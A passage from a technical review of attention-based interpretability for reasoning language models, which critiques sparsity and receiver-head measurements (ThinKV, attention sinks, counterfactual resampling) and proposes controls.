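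Zhang and colleagues give an example from R1-Qwen-1.5B. The problem is to write 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) in the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model writes "C is 0" and leaves out the −24. Averaged over all heads, the attention from "C is 0" goes mostly to nearby words. One reasoning-focus head in layer 16 attends about five times more strongly than the average to the earlier statement that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored.

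The trace doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model confused the r³ term with the constant. The model had already dropped the −24 when it combined the terms into 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, so C is 0 in that expression. The example does show that an average can hide a strong link in one head, but that link doesn't explain the mistake.

Li and colleagues compared selected heads with all heads more systematically. In reinforcement learning, they gave extra weight to tokens with high WAAD or FAI scores and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The three versions of this method reached 38.2% to 39.2% with scores from selected local or global heads, and 36.5% to 36.7% with scores averaged over all heads. Ordinary training reached 37.1%, as did giving extra weight to random tokens. The paper reports no error bars, but all three versions lost their advantage over ordinary training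 when the team averaged scores over all heads.

Similarly, Nie and colleagues found that adding a few good heads to the best one slightly improved the ranking of steps, but adding more soon stopped helping or made the ranking worse. *Counting on Thinking* chooses heads on one set of data and evaluates them on another, a sensible precaution for this kind of work.

To see how this could affect a layer's sparsity, suppose a layer has 32 heads and the context has 10,000 tokens. Thirty heads each put 60% of their attention on the first token and 1% on each of the last 40 tokens. The other two are receiver heads, which also put 60% on the first token but put 5% on each of eight tokens in an earlier planning sentence.

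In the average row, the first token has a weight of 0.6, so the cut-off is 0.006. Each recent token counts, with a weight of about 0.0094, but the tokens in the planning sentence have a weight of only 0.0031 each and don't. The layer's sparsity is 99.59%, and it stays the same if the receiver heads turn to another distant sentence or join the other heads in attending to recent text. At least four of the 32 heads would have to focus on the planning sentence for its tokens to count, and that would lower sparsity by only 0.08 percentage points. If the 30 ordinary heads widened their attention from 40 recent tokens to 50, sparsity would fall by 0.10 points.

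In this example, sparsity changes more when the ordinary heads attend to recent text slightly differently than when the receiver heads attend to something else entirely. Real layers are more complicated, and *ThinKV* also takes the largest score among heads that share keys before averaging, which would preserve more of what a single unusual head does. But its three levels could still come mainly from ordinary heads.

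R1-Llama-8B would be a good model for testing whether specialised heads produce the three levels of sparsity that Ramachandran and colleagues show in layer 10. One of the heads that Zhang and colleagues plot is in the same layer, if both papers number layers the same way. Researchers could measure the sparsity of each of the layer's 32 heads along a trace, then recompute the layer average without its receiver and reasoning-focus heads. If the three levels remained, these heads would not be their source. If the levels disappeared, they would be linked to the heads that select particular parts of the reasoning, and researchers could then examine which sentences those heads attend to at each level.

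## How the measurement itself can create patterns

Sparsity can change while the kind of reasoning stays the same, because it also depends on how much attention the first token receives, how long the text is, how researchers combine the attention heads and which token the model is writing. The number of peaks also depends on how researchers smooth the histogram. Most of these effects are known from other settings, but nobody appears to have tested whether they contribute to ThinKV's three levels, so their role there is only inferred.

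### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A sink is a token, usually the first, that takes a large attention weight whatever its content. The researchers showed how much a model can depend on sinks by running Llama-2-13B on a long book with a cache of only 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the most recent 1,024 tokens, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When it held the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning.

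One explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Training can easily settle on the first token because every later token can attend to it. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them adds almost nothing to the head's output. They call a head dormant when it contributes this little.

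*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single softmax layer needs an attention sink to solve one simple task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at all other positions. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at those other positions, its output could stay near zero only if those tokens had values near zero, but then it couldn't compute their average at the trigger. Nearly all the weight at those positions therefore has to go to the first token, which serves as the sink. A form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve the same task without a sink.

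Sinks affect sparsity because the 1% cut-off depends on the largest weight in the row. The earlier row had eight weights (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.012, 0.005 and 0.003). If the first token is the sink and its weight rises to 0.90 while the others shrink in proportion, the other seven become 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125, 0.0075, 0.003, 0.00125 and 0.00075.

| | Sink at 0.60 | Sink at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
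| Cut-off | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Weights below the cut-off | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Sparsity | 25% | 50% |
| Sparsity with the sink left out | 0% | 0% |
| 80% share | 25% | 12.5% |
| Entropy | 1.21 | 0.46 |

In this example, a rise of 1.8 in the sink's score, or an equal fall in all the other scores, doubles sparsity without changing the relative weights of the other seven tokens. The 80% share and entropy also indicate more concentrated attention, so switching to another measure doesn't remove the problem, but leaving the sink out of the calculation does.

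In a long row, a strong sink also limits how low sparsity can go. If the largest weight is m, each token at or above the cut-off has a weight of at least 0.01m, so the number of such tokens is at most

1 + (1 − m) / 0.01m

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. At most 115 tokens can reach the cut-off in the first case and 21 in the second, so sparsity in a row of 10,000 tokens would be at least 98.85% and 99.79%. Three levels of sparsity would have to fit into the narrow range above that minimum, where a modest change in the first token's weight can affect sparsity as much as any change in the rest of the row.

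A head's use of its sink can also depend on the kind of text. Guo's group describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia prose and active on computer code. Switching it off made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on prose. Expressions of doubt are mostly prose, while ThinKV's execution segments contain code and equations. A layer with many such heads could therefore have high sparsity during doubt and low sparsity during execution, which would explain the unexpected order that Ramachandran and colleagues report. The model's attention would really change, but the change would depend on whether the text looks like prose or code rather than on the model's uncertainty.

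Ramachandran and colleagues do not describe removing sinks before measuring sparsity. To check the sinks' effect, researchers could plot the sink's weight along each trace, then recompute sparsity without it. If the three levels appeared in the sink's weight but not in the recomputed sparsity, they would mostly reflect how many heads were dormant. Removing only the first token might not be enough. In a test sentence that Guo and colleagues used with OLMo-7B, a full stop was also a sink, and the two tokens together received over 90% of the attention in layer 24.

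GPT-OSS-20B is a natural comparison because its heads have a learned constant in the softmax denominator, which *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) calls an additive sink. A head can assign some of its weight to this sink, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1. The constant reduces every token's weight by the same factor, including the largest, so it doesn't change the sparsity of a single head. GPT-OSS-20B is also the model in which some layers lacked clear levels. This would be expected if sinks produced the clear levels in the Llama models, but GPT-OSS-20B's windowed layers are an equally good explanation.

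### Longer texts

The fraction of small weights can also drift as a trace grows, depending on how the scores of new tokens compare with the highest score so far. The table gives approximate sparsity under three simple assumptions.

| Assumption about the scores | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens are above the cut-off at any length | 90% | 99% |
| Scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 | 83% | 94% |
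| One token in ten has the top score and the rest are 5 lower | 90% | 90% |

The first row describes a head that attends only to recent text. As the text gets longer, the head uses the same number of tokens but ignores more of the earlier ones.

The second row follows an argument in *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), which compares the largest of many random scores with a typical one. The largest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.85. The cut-off is always 4.6 below the top score, so as the top score rises, the cut-off rises with it and more tokens fall below it. Real scores are neither independent nor normal. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) also assumes independent scores, but calls that assumption a baseline rather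 than a literal description of trained attention.

In the third row, the scores have already reached their fixed upper limit. Adding tokens makes every weight smaller, but the cut-off shrinks by the same factor, so sparsity stays at 90%. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that all softmax attention over a finite vocabulary eventually becomes diluted in this way. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among n tokens, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so no token can keep a fixed share of the attention as n grows if δ stays bounded. The theorem is compatible with claims that attention becomes sparser in longer texts, because it concerns the absolute size of the weights, while ThinKV's rule compares them with the largest.

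Veličković's group also measured δ on about 4,000 tokens of code. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. A head with δ below 4.6 has zero sparsity under the 1% rule at any length, because even its lowest-scoring token is above the cut-off. In a head with the average δ, only tokens within about 1.1 of the lowest score fall below the cut-off. This is hard to reconcile with the sparsity above 95% reported for OPT, so the effect of length probably varies a lot between models and heads.

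Some theoretical results use a different definition of sparsity. In *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) call a row ρ-sparse if at least one of its L weights exceeds 1/(Lρ). They derive a lower bound on the probability that a row is ρ-sparse and conclude that sparsity intensifies with length. But the threshold falls as the text grows, which makes the criterion easier to meet. With ρ = 0.01, a row of 1,000 tokens needs a weight above 0.1, while a row of 10,000 needs one above only 0.01. The result therefore doesn't imply that ThinKV's fraction of small weights also rises with length.

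Measured sparsity does rise with text length in at least one model. *SampleAttention* (2024) tested ChatGLM2-6B on finding a fact hidden in a long text, and measured how much of the cache the model could ignore while keeping 95% of the attention weight. That share rose from 88.0% at 4,000 tokens to 95.8% at 128,000. The number of tokens needed still grew about elevenfold, from roughly 490 to 5,450, because the text became 32 times longer. ChatGLM2-6B isn't a reasoning model, and it was reading long prompts instead of writing reasoning traces.

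If similar drift occurs in reasoning traces, it is a bigger problem for ThinKV's labels than for its peaks. Suppose 100 tokens are above the cut-off whenever the model expresses doubt, and 200 whenever it calculates. At 2,000 tokens, sparsity is 95% during doubt and 90% during calculation. At 4,000 tokens, it is 97.5% and 95%. Calculation at 4,000 tokens has the same sparsity as doubt at 2,000, so no fixed threshold can separate them at both lengths. The peaks are harder to attribute to drift, which on its own usually spreads out a histogram. In the first row of the table, it would give one peak near 100% with a tail of lower values from early in the trace.

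Ramachandran and colleagues average their thresholds over whole calibration traces and apply them at every position, and they state no correction for length. Researchers could check for drift with length by reporting the number of tokens above the cut-off as well as the fraction, or by measuring sparsity over only the latest 1,000 tokens. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* avoids this problem when comparing models because it tests them all at the same text lengths.

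### Position effects in receiver heads

Receiver-head scores have a related problem, which Bogdan and colleagues describe in an appendix. A sentence's position affects its score in two opposing ways.

Dilution lowers the scores of later sentences because, unlike earlier ones, they never have a period of little competition for attention. By sentence 20, perhaps only two sentences attract much attention, and each could receive half of the attention from the next few sentences. By sentence 100 there may be ten, each receiving a tenth.

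Proximity raises the scores of later sentences. Sentences tend to attend more to nearby text, and the sentences that come after a late sentence are all close to it. In a trace of 120 sentences, at most 19 sentences lie between sentence 100 and any sentence that could attend to it, compared with up to 99 for sentence 20. Excluding the four nearest sentences from each score reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

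Bogdan's group sees no reason to expect the two effects, dilution and proximity, to cancel. They could undermine the finding that planning, doubt and checking receive more attention than calculation, because different kinds of sentence tend to occur at different points in a trace. The researchers ran exploratory checks, found no sign that position invalidated any of their results, and made no further correction. Self-checking sentences score highly even though they come mostly in the second half of a trace, where dilution should lower their scores. This suggests that dilution doesn't explain their high scores, but proximity could still be raising them.

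A position-matched control would settle this, and the same method would work for ThinKV:

1. Pair each sentence that expresses doubt with a calculation from the same trace, no more than a few sentences away.
2. Subtract the calculation's score (or sparsity) from that of the doubtful sentence.
3. Average the differences within each trace, then across traces.
4. Swap the labels at random within pairs, recalculate the average, and repeat this thousands of times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

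The matching can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 tokens are above the cut-off throughout a trace, whatever the model is doing. If doubt typically occurs around token 8,000 and calculation around token 4,000, an unmatched comparison gives a sparsity of 98.75% for doubt and 97.5% for calculation. The matched difference would be almost zero, because the gap comes from the tokens' positions and not from the kind of reasoning.

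### Combining the heads

Averaging attention across a layer's heads can lower its measured sparsity when the heads attend to different tokens. Where heads share keys, ThinKV introduces another problem by taking the largest score in each group before applying softmax. All the models in its sparsity plots have such heads.

Adding a constant to all the scores in a row does not change their softmax weights. If every score rises by 6, for example, each exponential grows by the same factor. But such constants can change the result of taking the largest score from several heads. The table shows two heads that share keys and attend to four tokens.

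| Row of scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Larger score from A and B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| Head B with 6 added throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 75% |
| Larger score from A and the raised B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 75% |

Head A attends almost entirely to token 1 and head B to token 4. Taking the larger of the two heads' scores for each token keeps both peaks, and half the tokens fall below the cut-off. Adding 6 to all of head B's scores doesn't change what either head attends to. But head B now has the largest score for every token (tied with head A on token 1), so the pooled row no longer shows head A's focus on token 1, and sparsity rises to 75%. Averaging the two heads' weights would give 50% both before and after the change.

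Such shifts are likely in real models. The keys in a group usually have something in common, so each can be written as their average, k̄, plus a remainder. A query's score for token i is then

q·kᵢ / √d = q·k̄ / √d + q·(kᵢ − k̄) / √d

The first term is the same for every token, so it does not affect a head's own weights. But it differs between heads and changes with the query at every decode step. When this term becomes larger in one head than in another, the pooled sparsity can jump even if every head still attends to the same tokens.

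No published test shows whether this happens often enough to create peaks. Ramachandran and colleagues describe the pooling but don't compare it with other ways of combining heads. The simplest check is to apply softmax within each head before taking the largest weight, which removes the constants.

### Counting the peaks

*ThinKV* doesn't report h, the width of the bumps in its smoothed histograms. One common default sets h to the standard deviation of the readings multiplied by M^(−1/5), where M is the number of readings. With this default, h would be 0.21 standard deviations for a trace of 2,468 tokens and 0.16 for one of 9,000. Longer traces would therefore get less smoothing and tend to show more peaks.

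The rule assumes that the readings are independent, but successive decode steps share almost all their context and often belong to the same sentence. If sparsity stays roughly constant within segments of 200 tokens, a 9,000-token trace has only 45 largely independent values. The rule would then give an h of 0.47 standard deviations, nearly three times as wide as with 9,000 independent values.

If each segment had its own typical sparsity, drawn from one bell-shaped distribution, and the readings varied little within a segment, the 9,000 readings would form 45 tight clusters with chance gaps between them. A narrow h would turn some of those gaps into dips, creating peaks even though the segments didn't fall into distinct types.

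This is a serious concern for plots of individual traces, but a less serious one for the calibration if it was as strict as the printed algorithm.

Hartigan's dip test checks for multiple peaks without smoothing. It starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of readings at or below each value. If a distribution has a single peak, this curve gets steadily steeper up to the peak and then steadily flatter. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve with that shape. It is near zero for a large sample with one peak, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the readings have one value and half have another.

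Researchers usually judge whether a dip is too large to be chance by comparing it with dips from simulated independent readings. If the real readings are correlated, this comparison finds extra peaks too often, so the simulation has to preserve the relationship between neighbouring readings, as with Silverman's test. Taking one reading per segment and combining many traces would also help, but researchers would first have to adjust for differences in average sparsity between traces, because those differences could also create peaks.

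Even a clear positive result from the dip test would show only that the distribution has more than one peak. To support a claim of three peaks, researchers would also have to rule out two, for example with Silverman's test. No one appears to have published results from either test for sparsity in reasoning traces.

### The token being written

Attention also depends on the current token, because the query comes from it. One head in Gemma 7B becomes active when the model reaches an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Ran-Milo reproduces this example from Barbero and colleagues to show that real heads behave like the one in his trigger task. Such a head's sparsity can switch between two levels several times in a sentence.

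Guo and colleagues produced the same behaviour in a one-layer model. They trained it on sequences of characters in which each character usually depended on the one before. But when the current character was a "t", an "e" or a space, the model had to repeat the character before it. The head was active at those three characters and dormant at the other 61, so in this model the current character determined whether the head used its sink.

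ThinKV's labels could look sensible even if types of token, such as digits and words like "Wait", account for its three sparsity levels. Suppose digits and mathematical symbols have low sparsity wherever they occur, and make up 70% of the tokens in calculations but 10% elsewhere. If each label depends on a single sparsity measurement, as ThinKV's pseudocode indicates, calculations would get the execution label 70% of the time and other text 10% of the time. The labels would be informative about the reasoning, but no more so than a count of digits and symbols.

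Ramachandran and colleagues report that segments typically last 100 to 300 tokens. This is evidence against a pure token effect, since words and punctuation alternate much faster. But a stretch of text with many digits could still look like a low-sparsity phase on a plot that covers thousands of steps. The researchers report no control for the current token. One such control would be to subtract each token's average sparsity across many traces and look for peaks in what remains.

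A broader check would be to put the tokens of a finished trace in random order, run the model on the result and repeat the calibration. Shuffling preserves the text's length and tokens, and the method of combining heads. It should also preserve sinks, since *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that they persist even in sequences of random tokens. If the same layers still had three peaks, reasoning could not be the cause. If the peaks disappeared, a second test could shuffle whole sentences while keeping the words within each sentence in order. Any peaks that remained would come from features of individual sentences. If the peaks appeared only when the sentences were in their original order, they would be much better evidence of phases in the reasoning.

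## Experiments that intervene on attention and on the text

Even if the three sparsity levels remained after all these controls, they would only describe the model's attention, not show that it affects the reasoning. A head can put most of its weight on a sentence that has no influence on what the model writes next. To measure influence, researchers have to change something, such as a sentence or the model's access to it, and compare the results.

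### The 2019 debate over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers built on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to that word. On film reviews, the average Kendall correlation was 0.37, so the two rankings put a little over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order. On newsgroup posts, the correlation was only about 0.1.

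Jain and Wallace also replaced the model's attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Randomly shuffling the review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text instead of having the model compute them. A classifier that combines 179 words into one score can reach the same score in many ways, so finding a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first.

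Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights carried useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. This network predicted diabetes from hospital notes with an F1 score of 0.753 when given the original weights, and 0.503 when given weights from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The original weights also gave better results on two film-review datasets, but both sets of weights did equally well on a fourth task, classifying types of anaemia.

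*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The numbers from that debate therefore don't carry over to a model with a thousand heads, but two of the underlying problems do.

One is that a token's vector contains information about other tokens. In a BiLSTM, the vector for "waste" also reflects the words around it, so a large weight on it may not be a response to the word itself. When Jain and Wallace used a network without this mixing, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In a transformer, every layer above the first receives vectors that earlier layers have mixed.

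A weight's effect also depends on the value vector it multiplies, as Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out for transformers in 2020. A weight of 0.60 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output. A weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.20, over three times as much. Attention sinks are the extreme case, with very large weights on very short value vectors.

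Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, score each segment of a trace with integrated gradients instead of attention weights. This method adds up a token's gradient as the input changes step by step from a neutral baseline to the real text. They find that only a small fraction of a trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. They also check whether the tokens in a segment all push the answer in the same direction, and treat a mixture of directions as a sign of reflection. These scores are a closer measure of influence than attention weights, but they don't show what the model would have written without the segment.

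### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues tested this directly by having the model rewrite its traces from different points. For each sentence, their method has four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model write 100 continuations, each with a final answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that open with a sentence similar in meaning to the original.
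4. Measure how far the final answers in the two sets differ.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where P(a) is the share of continuations without the original sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with it. The divergence is zero when the two sets have the same answers in the same proportions.

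Suppose that without a given sentence, 70% of continuations end in "20 bits" and 30% in "19 bits", and that with the sentence, 10% end in "20 bits" and 90% in "19 bits". The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03.

If 80 of the first 100 continuations had opened with nearly the same sentence as the original, they would have had nearly the same answers too. Skipping step 3 would leave them in and reduce the divergence from 1.03 to about 0.06, and the sentence would look unimportant only because the model tends to write it anyway.

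Bogdan's group judged similarity by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into a vector, then measuring the angle between the vectors. They set the cut-off at the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements must count as different, and some of these may still mean much the same as the originals.

In both R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Llama-8B, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. In the trace about the binary digits of a base-16 number, the most important sentence proposes converting the number to decimal. The chance of reaching the correct answer had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply at this one. The paper lists five replacements for this sentence. The two that led to the correct answer proposed converting the entire number, while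 two of the three that failed proposed looking at individual digits.

Calculations often leave few usable replacements, because the model tends to write the same calculation again. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten replacements are unreliable. But small samples tend to exaggerate KL divergence, because chance differences between the two sets add to it. This bias would make calculations seem more important, so it can't explain why they rank below planning and doubt.

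The ranking depends on what the experiment measures. Bogdan's group also tried an older method, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Under this method, calculations changed the answers most, and the decimal-conversion sentence no longer stood out. The two results are compatible, because a plan has little effect on an immediate answer when the model hasn't carried it out yet, while a calculation supplies a number that the model can use at once. But replacing a calculation makes little difference to the final answer if the model would have done the same calculation a few sentences later.

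### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention suppression blocks the model's access to part of the text without changing the text. Bogdan and colleagues fed finished traces back to R1-Qwen-14B and, in every head of every layer, blocked all later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence. At each later token, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the block. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over a later sentence to measure the chosen sentence's effect on it.

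Replacing a sentence measures its total effect, including its influence through the text that follows. Suppressing attention to the sentence measures something closer to its direct effect, because the later text stays in place. For example, once the model has converted the base-16 number to 419,430, it can work from that result even if it can no longer attend to the sentence that proposed the conversion.

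The two methods agreed only loosely on which sentences affect which later ones. The Spearman rank correlation averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. It averaged 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where more of the total effect should be direct. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the methods measure different effects and resampling is noisy. Suppression also leaves a gap in the model's own text, which never happened in training, so some of the measured change may come from the gap itself and not from the missing content.

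In the binary-digits trace, suppression identified a chain of four sentences. The first, sentence 12, is a proposal to check for leading zeros. The second is the observation that the decimal method gives 19 bits instead of 20, and the third is the question of why the answers differ. The last, sentence 66, is the suggestion that leading zeros don't count. Sentences 12 and 66 are about 1,600 tokens apart at the average sentence length. ThinKV would label the text between them about twelve times, but the labels would not show that the two sentences are connected.

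### Do sentences that receive attention have more influence?

These experiments can test whether the sentences that receiver heads attend to most also have larger effects on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues ranked the sentences in each trace by the attention they received from the top 64 receiver heads, and compared this ranking with each sentence's average effect on sentences more than four places later. The average correlation was 0.22 when they measured effects by replacement (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30) and 0.19 when they measured them by suppression (0.10 to 0.28).

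These correlations are positive but weak. A correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even a perfect measure of influence would have a correlation below 1 here, because the estimated effects are noisy. Receiver-head scores take much less computation than the alternatives, since replacing every sentence in 20 traces of average length would require generating up to 288,000 continuations. The scores may be useful as a quick guide to which sentences deserve a closer look, but they are too weakly related to influence to replace the experiments.

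A sentence's position may explain some of the correlation, because proximity can increase both attention and influence. The matched comparison described earlier would show how much of the correlation remains after accounting for position.

Both correlations also concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer, and effects on the two can differ considerably. Self-checking sentences receive a lot of attention from receiver heads, but they have lower counterfactual importance than sentences that express planning or doubt. This makes sense if most checks confirm what the model has already found, because such a check can prompt dozens of further sentences without changing the answer.

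In one of the paper's examples, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It arrives at 89, then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of four later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32 each. The correct difference is 90. The model had missed one of the 4s in the units place, and none of the checks found the error, so the trace ended in a wrong answer.

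### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also switched off receiver heads to see whether the model could reason without them. They used 32 mathematics problems that R1-Qwen-14B solves between 10% and 90% of the time, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers, so that a difference in depth couldn't explain the results.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
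|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads had no significant effect. Removing 256 lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points, with little difference between the two kinds. Removing receiver heads did significantly more damage than removing controls only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads (p = 0.02). The gap was about the same when the team excluded attempts that hit the length limit without reaching an answer.

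This is moderate evidence that receiver heads are more important than average. The p-value isn't corrected for the three sizes of removal the team tried, and a standard correction would raise it to about 0.06. In some late layers, most heads counted as receiver heads, so the controls were the least selective heads and overlapped with the receiver group. The overlap would reduce the measured difference between the groups, but using the least selective heads as controls would exaggerate it if those heads tend to have little effect on the model.

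The experiment also can't show why receiver heads matter. Switching off a head removes everything it does, including any work unrelated to the sentences it focuses on. A narrower test would leave the heads running and block only their attention to the few sentences they focus on, then compare the effect with that of blocking their attention to other sentences at similar positions.

### Changing a single token

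Li and colleagues, who described the rhythm of preplan and anchor tokens, tested whether anchors influence later text. They chose some positions where the token receives a lot of attention from later tokens (high FAI) and others where it receives little. At each position, they forced the model to write one of its most likely candidates, then let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token.

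The Jaccard overlap between the new continuation and the original is the number of distinct content words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Across 70 mathematics problems, it averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI tokens. The high-FAI changes caused more divergence in 87.14% of trials, or 61 of the 70 problems.

The effect is consistent in direction but modest in size. If two continuations have vocabularies of equal size, an overlap of 0.534 means they share about 70% of their content words, and 0.631 means about 77%. Li's group concludes that changes at low-FAI tokens mostly affect local phrasing. That may be true of the examples they print, but on average those changes still replaced nearly a quarter of the content words.

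The experiment changes the token but doesn't intervene on attention, so it doesn't show that attention causes the divergence. High-FAI tokens may be more meaningful, and replacing a number or the name of a method is likely to change a solution more than replacing "the", whatever the attention pattern. A fairer comparison would match tokens by type, position and the model's uncertainty about them. The experiment is also limited to the token level, so it doesn't show whether a 128-token segment with a particular sparsity has a special role.

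### Tests of ThinKV's segments

Ramachandran and colleagues adapted two of Bogdan's methods to segments labelled by sparsity. Both tests used GPT-OSS-20B, the model with the ambiguous layers.

The first experiment used KL divergence over 50 continuations to compare the distribution of final answers with and without each segment. On AIME and LiveCodeBench problems, reasoning segments were the most important, followed by execution and then transition segments. A few transition segments had unusually high importance. These contained backtracking, and removing them sent the model into an endless loop.

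The model may have looped because it lost its record of having rejected an approach, and so kept retrying it. Ramachandran's group also saw loops in a separate test on R1-Llama-8B when they let ThinKV delete old segments from the cache completely. Keeping at least four tokens from each segment avoided the problem. ThinKV deleted segments of every type in that test, so the result doesn't show that transitions in particular prevent looping.

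In the second test, the team blocked attention to one segment at a time and measured the effect on later segments. In their AIME example, earlier segments had less influence after each new transition. Execution segments depended heavily on the text since the last transition, while transition segments depended only weakly on anything earlier. The team takes this as support for the sparsity levels, in which transition segments attend to few tokens and execution segments to many.

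This support is weaker than it seems, because the labels come from attention. If a segment attends to few tokens, blocking its access to any one earlier segment is less likely to remove something it was attending to, whether or not the text expresses doubt. The result suggests that sparsity affects which text the model uses, but it doesn't show that the label "transition" is correct.

Earlier segments might also lose influence gradually with distance as the trace grows, with or without transitions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing equally distant pairs of segments, some with a transition between them and some without. If transitions change the course of the reasoning, influence should be lower across a transition than across the same amount of uninterrupted calculation.

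None of these experiments changes sparsity itself. Researchers could change it by multiplying the attention scores in ThinKV's chosen layers by a constant before softmax. A constant above 1 widens the gaps between scores and raises sparsity, and one below 1 lowers it, while the tokens keep the same ranking by score. Researchers could raise sparsity in a calculating segment to the level typical of transitions and see whether the model becomes more likely to express doubt. If nothing changed, sparsity in those layers would more likely be a by-product of what the model is doing than a cause of it.

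### Why doubt ranks high in one study and low in the other

Both studies rank planning, or the "reasoning" segments that should contain it, above calculation. They disagree about doubt. In Bogdan's results, uncertainty and backtracking are more important than calculation, while in ThinKV's results transitions are the least important type. The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

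| | Bogdan and colleagues | Ramachandran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Problems | Ten that the model sometimes solves | AIME and LiveCodeBench |
| Source of the labels | GPT-4o reads the text | Attention sparsity |
| Unit | One sentence, about 29 tokens | A segment of 128 tokens or more |
| Comparison | A sentence with a different meaning | The same trace without the segment |

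The labels may account for much of the disagreement. In the annotated rhombus trace, much of the segment labelled reasoning expresses doubt. If this is common, some important doubt is being counted as reasoning. Keywords don't resolve this ambiguity either. The most important sentence in the binary-digits trace begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate". GPT-4o labelled it as planning, but "Alternatively" is on ThinKV's list of transition keywords.

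Segment length has a similar effect. A 128-token segment contains about four sentences, so an expression of doubt often shares its segment with the plan or calculation that follows. The segment's importance then describes the group of sentences as a whole.

The exceptions in ThinKV's results can also reverse a ranking. Suppose nine transition segments have an importance of 0.02 and one has an importance of 1.00, while every execution segment has 0.08. The typical transition segment is less important than the typical execution segment, but the average transition segment is more important, at 0.118. Bogdan's group reports averages, so if ThinKV's ranking describes typical segments, both studies could be right about the same data.

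What I would call the deepest difference is in the comparisons themselves.

 

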